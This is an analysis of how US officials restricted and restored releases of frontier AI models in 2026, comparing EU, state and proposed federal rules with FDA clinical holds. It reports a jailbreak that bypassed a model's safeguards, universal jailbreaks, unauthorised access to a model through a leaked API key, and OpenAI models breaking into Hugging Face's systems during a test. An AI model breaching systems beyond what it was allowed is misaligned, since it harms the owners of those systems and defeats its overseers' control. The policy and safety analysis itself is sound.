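The government was already testing models before that summer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. CAISI renegotiated those agreements in May and added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let CAISI test models before release, but participation was voluntary.

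Officials disagreed about whether to go further. Roll Call (2026) reported that the administration considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model. A&O Shearman, a law firm, describes the final limit of 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

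Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. He gave agencies 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not be covered.

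Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can then have the model before the public does.

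A developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision has little basis for challenging it. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that the record is classified and the order does not define a standard for designating a model.

The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, work that had overwhelmed maintainers during Project Glasswing.

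Trump ruled out using the framework as authority for mandatory licensing. But he left agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one to require a licence for two models.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the company released the models. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

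The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those who worked for Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the ban did not cover. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic described the method in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research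 and found no risks beyond those other public models already posed.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the directive, saying it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," S&P Global reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. His answer does not establish that CAISI had tested the bypass before Lutnick sent the letter.

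### Was using the model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. He cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the Export Administration Regulations, allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

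Both powers require an export, but Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send requests to a server and get answers back. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests existing law did not cover it.

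The government could reply that access is nearly as good as possession, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the same regulations, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled person could partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to an AI model an export when the possibility of reconstructing source code does not have that effect for a compiled program.

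The directive was also much broader than the military intelligence rule it cited. That rule applies to particular countries, but the directive would have required Anthropic to get a licence to serve a customer in Canada or Japan. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Members of Congress had already sent a letter on 18 June questioning the new use of these powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

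According to Kessler, an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. One department could therefore take a product away from hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon. That speed would be valuable in a real emergency, but nobody outside the department has to check the evidence first.

### How access returned

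Anthropic got the models back through negotiation. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the work had produced "significant progress", and exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic.

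| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Any customer | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | US organisations approved by the government |
| 1 July | Any customer | The approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This order makes sense if officials trusted the organisations using Mythos 5 more than they trusted the filters on Fable 5. It also let critical infrastructure providers resume their defensive work while the argument about the filters continued.

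The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick publicly explained that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). This explanation is too vague for another company to use as a guide.

Anthropic says its new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and that CAISI had tested the safeguards. It also says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately summarizes their view, it undermines the case for the directive, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick acted.

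Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It did not describe these promises as conditions for lifting the controls.

The dispute had shown that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure.

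### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* attributes the request to two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had not originally planned to restrict access, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*.

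A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. That same day, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would begin with a limited preview.

The preview opened on 26 June to roughly 20 customers, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press report in The Journal. OpenAI did not name the customers, who could use GPT-5.6 through the API and Codex. The restriction covered Sol, the strongest model in the series at hacking, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna.

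OpenAI announced that Sol was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not combine them into a working attack by itself. OpenAI's rules therefore allowed a general release. The company said it was releasing the model in phases partly because benchmarks could not capture every possible use, but it attributed the small initial group to the government's request.

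OpenAI objected to making such requests the "long-term default", arguing that they keep the best tools from ordinary users, developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It agreed this time because it thought cooperating was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, while officials were still writing the framework.

OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release all three models to the public two days later. It expanded the preview worldwide in the meantime, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The restricted stage had lasted 13 days.

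A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had given OpenAI the "green light" after more meetings and further testing by CAISI. OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. A White House official rejected the "green light" description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models. Neither the source nor the official identified a test result that Sol had to achieve.

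### Did officials approve each customer?

In a memo to staff, quoted by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for the preview. But in its public announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) best explains the difference. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it sent names to the government, that officials gave feedback, and that customers had to be cleared before they got access. So OpenAI apparently proposed the customers, officials reviewed them, and OpenAI gave them access only after a favourable answer.

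In practice, officials approved the customers on the list, though they had no formal power to do so. The White House's denial is therefore accurate about the law but misleading about how the preview worked. These accounts don't show how much officials changed the list, because none mentions a customer that officials rejected.

OpenAI was also less free to refuse because the government had just used a legal power against Anthropic. A company that ignored the request could reasonably have feared a letter like the one of 12 June. Nothing in the reporting shows that officials made such a threat, and OpenAI had been discussing its plans with them since before Anthropic's models went offline.

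### Security and informal licensing

Officials had good reason to worry about these models. Anthropic had warned in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, complained that the company had frightened Washington, but conceded that there was "some truth" in its warning. If a filter failed, attackers could find serious flaws before anyone noticed. A delay of about two weeks is a small harm compared with that, particularly when the government had not finished its framework.

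This argument supports a short preview of a new model better than it supports the recall of Fable 5. The preview made OpenAI's customers wait a little longer for a new product, while the recall took away one that Anthropic's customers were already using. The reason for the recall was a bypass that seems to have given attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

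The US government did not apply the same standard to everyone. The universal jailbreaks that the UK's AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.6 were more serious than the narrow bypass of Fable 5, but OpenAI was still able to put Sol on general release after working on fixes. The government may have a good explanation, such as Mythos-class models being somewhat more capable, but it has not published one.

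Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the result a "backdoor licensing regime" built from laws meant for other purposes. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, describes an informal licensing system without consistent rules or public transparency. A company in such a system cannot know in advance how to get a release approved and has no established way to appeal.

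Critics also warn that officials could use this discretion to favour some companies. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude. This does not show that the dispute influenced the directive, but published criteria would have let outsiders check whether Anthropic's treatment followed from the evidence.

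The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, but it could publish who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can challenge it. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### The testing process since August

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the deadline at the start of August and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. They decided to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that the government would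 not necessarily "broadcast" information merely because it was unclassified.

Most of what is publicly known comes from people familiar with the process. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. Her source said officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies were told to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, and officials from several parts of the government would review them.

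During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer has to limit its own employees' access. Strict enforcement could restrict internal deployment for up to a month. Most developers' own rules impose no such restriction on a model below their highest thresholds.

The framework appears to leave out models with downloadable weights. That spares smaller developers some work, though some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models the government has reviewed. It also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials.

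In Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework in September. That month the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for the records. But it later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

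CAISI's role is mainly technical. It tests models and safeguards, and its work preceded both the return of Fable 5 and the general release of GPT-5.6. But the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Secretary signed the letters to Anthropic. A favourable CAISI result can help a company persuade officials to end a restriction, but no rule in the public record requires them to end it.

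### The government's part in the Astra release

OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review under the framework before releasing it in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had gone through its "standard testing process" with the government. He would not describe that process, saying he did not want to misstate its details. He did not say which agencies tested Astra, whether the NSA's director had designated it a covered model, or whether officials helped choose its first users.

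OpenAI nevertheless appears to have controlled the hold itself, from the voluntary delay in August to the decision that its safeguards were sufficient. The government was one of Astra's alpha testers, so it both reviewed the model and benefited from early access to it.

Officials had a more direct say over Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 that autumn, because they helped vet each new organisation seeking the highest level of access.

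## What do laws and bills say about stopping or restoring a release?

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model. California has no such power under its frontier AI law, and New York deleted a ban on unreasonably risky releases about three months after its governor signed it. Three proposals in Congress would let the US government block dangerous models, but none is law. US drug regulators have a more developed procedure, in which they give written reasons for a hold and have a deadline for answering a request to lift it.

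### When a provider in Europe finds the risk unacceptable

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Meta chose not to sign the code in 2025, but providers that don't sign must still obey the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

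A company that signs this chapter of the Code of Practice sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, dividing risk into tiers and leaving a safety margin. It must then judge whether the model's risk is acceptable before proceeding with development or release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

If the risk is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company must reduce it before proceeding. This may require keeping the model off the market, restricting its availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. The company adds safeguards and then reassesses the risk.

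A full stop is therefore possible but not automatic. The code's examples of safeguards include phased access, in which a provider starts with vetted users and admits more as monitoring results come in. This is similar to OpenAI's "trust-based access".

The code's main weakness for stopping a release is that the company judges its own model, though the code limits how casually it can do this. In the text published by the European Commission (2025), companies accept that they will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. A company that cannot rule out a danger would therefore find it hard to defend using a quick, basic test.

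### The Commission's power to withdraw a model

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to comply with certain duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Anthropic also negotiated its release from the US export controls in June, but the European procedure would end in a formal decision with enforceable terms.

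The European Commission can ask for measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts for the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 does not set the same condition for a withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect good evidence, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

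The EU AI Act gives providers the procedural rights in EU product law. The Commission must state the grounds for its decision and, except in urgent cases, let the provider respond before it decides. The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts. But Article 93 sets no deadline for answering a provider that says it has fixed the problem, and no test for putting the model back on sale.

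The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It therefore had no power to recall a model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 or released Fable 5 in June, but it had that power by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The Commission does not appear to have used it by early December.

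### What California can enforce

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the New York and California laws, describes SB 53 as focused on transparency and reporting rather than limits on deployment. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model. The law does not let the state block a release, whatever the developer's tests show.

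The law can punish a developer for breaking its own rules, so a company violates the law if it releases a kind of model that its framework rules out. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. A fine that size would not deter a company from a release worth billions, though the lawsuit might embarrass it.

A developer can also rewrite its framework before a hold would delay a release. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law helps the public see such changes, but it gives nobody the power to reverse them.

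### The ban that New York removed

The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) did not let a large developer deploy a frontier model when that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as biological weapons. The state's attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to comply.

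Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 Hochul signed the replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not include the ban.

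| | Signed in December 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release that creates an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Not forbidden; the developer must publish and follow its own framework |
| The developer's own use of the model | Within the ban, except for developing or testing models | Not a deployment; the developer sends risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Court order to stop a violation | Available to the attorney general | No provision for one |
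| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The second row shows a change in the meaning of "deploy". In the first version, it included using a model, so an AI company might have broken the law by giving an unreasonably dangerous model to its own programmers. In the final version, a model is deployed only when someone outside the company, other than a tester, can use it.

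New York did not replace the ban with a waiting period. A developer may publish its report on a new model when it releases the model, which gives the public no time to object before release. A developer that significantly changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could loosen a rule weeks before explaining why.

A large developer still may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts, regardless of how dangerous the model is. The matching bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

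The final Act treats marginal risk more strictly than most company rules do. In its risk assessment, a developer may disregard the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but not if the only other source is another AI model.

Hochul had a point that the ban was not specific enough. "Unreasonable risk" is a familiar idea in American law, but courts usually apply it after an accident, when they can see what went wrong. It would have given little guidance to a developer deciding whether to release a new model. Legislators could have defined the tests a model must pass, but they removed the ban instead.

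Anthropic supported several of the state disclosure laws but has since argued that they are not enough. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a larger government role and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes.

### Three federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan introduced the revised FRONTIER Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

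The table is based on this comparison. "None described" means that Hashim and colleagues mention no such rule, though the full text may contain one.

| | MONITOR | FRONTIER | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a hold | Nobody has to; every covered model waits for approval | The government, by blocking a model | The Commerce Secretary, by blocking a release or ordering an emergency halt |
| Use during a hold | Approval concerns release, so staff could apparently use the model; no scheme for vetted users described | None described | Staff also have to wait for government testing; no scheme for vetted users described |
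| Who ends a hold | The government, by approving the release | The government, apparently | The Commerce Secretary, apparently, once the model meets federal standards |
| Deadline or appeal | None described | None described | None described |

MONITOR and FRONTIER differ mainly in what happens if officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, the model stays off the market until officials approve it, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay every release. Under FRONTIER, officials would have to act to block a release, so a slow regulator might let a dangerous model through.

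Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It would also change that approach by legally requiring permission for a release. In July, the White House insisted that OpenAI did not need permission to release GPT-5.6. Under MONITOR, a company could at least cite the statute when asking what it had to prove.

The proposals also differ in who does the testing. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment, so it would cover dangers from internal use, such as the Hugging Face breach. SAFE would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from unintended actions by their models. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

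SAFE would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not begin for 18 months. If the safety standards are among those measures, the Secretary could stop models during that time without any published standard for judging them. The June directive against Fable 5 had the same problem. Eighteen months is a long time in this industry, since Anthropic released three versions of Fable in the five months to November 2026.

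Even without an appeal procedure in the bill, a company could usually challenge a federal agency's final decision in court. Anthropic had less protection in June, because the export control statute excludes the ordinary form of judicial review. But a lawsuit can last longer than a model stays at the frontier, so a quick appeal within the agency would help most developers more.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer announced their outline only on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three. Restrepo wrote in July, in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), that the original FRONTIER bill could become the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier AI. That bill's Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte,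 has not formally joined the revised version. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to control how quickly AI systems can help build better ones. His November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and government control over the pace of frontier AI development. One of the limits would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

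This hold covers one kind of internal use. It starts automatically when a developer has a much stronger model and ends after a set period. During the hold, the developer and its evaluators could look for dangerous behaviour before the model influences the design of the next one.

A 90-day wait would allow at most four such steps a year, and a 60-day wait at most six, even if AI could do the rest of the work instantly. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. That would allow up to 26 steps a year, a much looser limit than the one Amodei wants in law.

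The wait limits the number of steps but not their size. It also depends on someone defining "much stronger". If the definition is a fixed jump in a test score, a developer could make several smaller improvements and never trigger the wait. A purely timed hold would also expire after 60 days even if the tests were unfinished. The wait would work better as a minimum that evaluators could extend if they had found a problem or had not finished testing.

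SAFE would address the same danger more flexibly. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing and other resources the company puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

### Objections to these powers

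Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development because he thinks that a pause is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Critics can make the same argument against his 60-day waiting period, since an American law would slow American companies while foreign ones carried on. The objection is weaker for a 60-day wait than for an indefinite pause, but it gets stronger as foreign developers catch up. Amodei's answer is to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips.

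Others distrust the people proposing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should police and regulate itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and a slowdown can benefit whoever is ahead. This argument is strongest against voluntary pacing by companies, and Amodei now wants binding law, but legislators should still check whether each rule reduces danger or mainly burdens smaller competitors. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's latest proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

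Officials with the power to block releases could also use it to favour some companies, as critics of the current informal system warn. This is a reason to pass a law that limits the power with published criteria, written reasons and an appeal, because officials have already shown that they can take a model away without a law designed for the purpose.

### How drug regulators stop and restart a trial

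The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long faced a similar problem, because patients may want a drug before anyone knows whether it is safe and effective. Its procedure is in Part 312 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA an application and can normally start 30 days later unless the agency objects. The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends an ongoing one. It can impose a hold if the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the agency has too little information to assess the risk. The second ground resembles OpenAI's "cannot rule out" finding about Astra.

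Before ordering a hold on a drug trial, the FDA tries to resolve the problem with the company, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. It can order a hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days. Once the company has responded to every issue, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or explain why it is keeping it. The trial cannot resume until the FDA agrees, even if it misses that deadline. A company that disagrees with the hold can ask the FDA to reconsider.

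The FDA can also impose a partial hold, such as stopping high doses while lower ones continue. Capability gating is a similar partial restriction on a model.

Some patients cannot join a trial and cannot wait for its results. Under "expanded access", the FDA can let them use the drug anyway if three conditions hold:

- They have a serious or life-threatening condition and no satisfactory alternative.
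- The possible benefit justifies the risk.
- Giving them the drug will not interfere with the trials needed to approve it.

The last condition exists because a patient who can get the drug directly has less reason to join a trial and risk receiving a placebo. If too many patients get the drug directly, nobody finds out whether it works.

To allow expanded access, the FDA asks for more evidence as the number of patients grows. For a large group, the company must also be actively seeking approval. Companies can usually charge patients only enough to recover certain costs, so expanded access does not become a profitable substitute for finishing the trials.

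Most of this could be adapted to AI. An official who blocks a model could be required to name the failed test or missing safeguard, and to answer the developer's response by a fixed date. A developer that wanted to give vetted users access in the meantime could be required to show that those users had a serious need, that no released model would meet it, and that serving them would not delay work on the missing safeguards. AI companies currently face no equivalent of the limit on charging. Anthropic, for example, set commercial prices for Project Glasswing partners who used up their free credits.

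Deadlines for AI would have to be much shorter than the FDA's. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, and the hold on Astra lasted 27. On the FDA's timetable, officials could have ended either hold before they owed a written explanation. It would suit AI better to give officials a few days to provide their reasons and a week or two to provide their answer, as long as they could extend the second deadline if they needed a particular test.

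### Where the drug comparison fails

A patient who takes an experimental drug mainly risks their own health and can consent to that risk. When a vetted user misuses a model, or someone steals the user's account, the victims may be strangers who did not consent. A user's need therefore cannot justify the risk in the way a dying patient's need can, and officials would have to weigh it against possible harm to other people.

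Drug trials also measure something more stable than AI safety tests do. A disease may become resistant to a drug, but attackers read about a model's tests and deliberately look for ways around its safeguards, so the evidence that justified lifting a hold can be out of date within weeks. An AI regulator would therefore need to be able to restore the hold quickly, and the developer would need to keep testing after release.

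A law that copied the FDA's procedure for clinical holds but covered only outside customers' access would miss the dangers of internal use and theft. A clinical hold only has to stop people from taking a drug, because the drug is harmless in a warehouse, but an AI model can still cause harm while its release is on hold.

The FDA can also judge a company's response using decades of experience with trials and agreed measures of whether patients got better. AI regulators have no comparable agreement on how hard a model's safeguards must be to break. Until they have one, a deadline would get a developer an answer sooner, but that answer would still depend heavily on who was in charge.

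## Does interim access defeat the purpose of a hold?

Interim access undermines some purposes of a hold and serves others. It makes misuse harder to prevent, and outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. But a hold meant to give defenders a head start achieves little unless some defenders can use the model. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test.

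### Four purposes of a hold

| Purpose | If vetted outsiders use the model | If the developer's staff use it |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Any of them could misuse it or lose control of an account | Staff and contractors could do the same, often with fewer filters |
| Containing the model | It can act on more systems | It can act on the developer's own systems, and perhaps reach others |
| Giving defenders time | They can find and repair flaws in their own software | Staff can find flaws, but somebody else usually has to repair them |
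| Buying time to build safeguards | The developer learns how people really use it, but has to support them | Staff can test the safeguards |

Most holds have more than one purpose, so a decision can help with one and hurt another. Project Glasswing gave defenders time but somewhat increased the risk of misuse. That may have been a good trade, but Anthropic could not have made it if its main aim had been containment.

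Public debate about Mythos Preview mostly concerned misuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urged policymakers to also ask what a very capable model will do when given a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfect restrictions. It added that misuse and loss of control can combine, since an unauthorised user might unintentionally cause an accident.

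### Who got into Mythos Preview?

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced, two weeks earlier. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find the model. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks.

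Anthropic described what was probably the same incident in its August Risk Report, according to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, which gave them access to several models, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. The dates and the involvement of contractors match Bloomberg's story, but the two accounts differ on how people got in, so they could describe separate incidents.

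The contractors could prompt the model and keep its answers, but they did not get its weights or any customer data. In April, Anthropic had seen no sign that the activity reached beyond the contractor's systems. Anthropic could end the access quickly, which would have been impossible if the weights had leaked.

Still, people whom Anthropic had not approved had access to Mythos Preview for two weeks despite the hold. Given how quickly the model found zero-days, a malicious group could have done a lot of harm in that time. The apparent lack of harm is due more to the intruders' intentions than to Anthropic's controls.

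The weak point was a supplier, not a Glasswing partner, so the incident provides little evidence about how well Anthropic vetted its partners. A full hold might have failed in the same way, because Anthropic could have kept using contractors to evaluate the model.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" and became likelier with each organisation Anthropic added. He estimated that thousands of people had access through the partner companies. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each person independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking access during the hold, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^n for n people, or about 5% for 50 people and 95% for 3,000. Lindner also concluded that China must already have obtained the model, but he offered no evidence beyond the ease of this break-in.

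Anthropic had a much larger problem with contractors at the same time, though it wasn't specific to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an error that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and let about 50,000 contractors use Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Only the companies that hired these contractors had vetted them. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. A count of approved customers would have missed all of these contractors because they were not customers.

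### Do paying customers shorten a hold?

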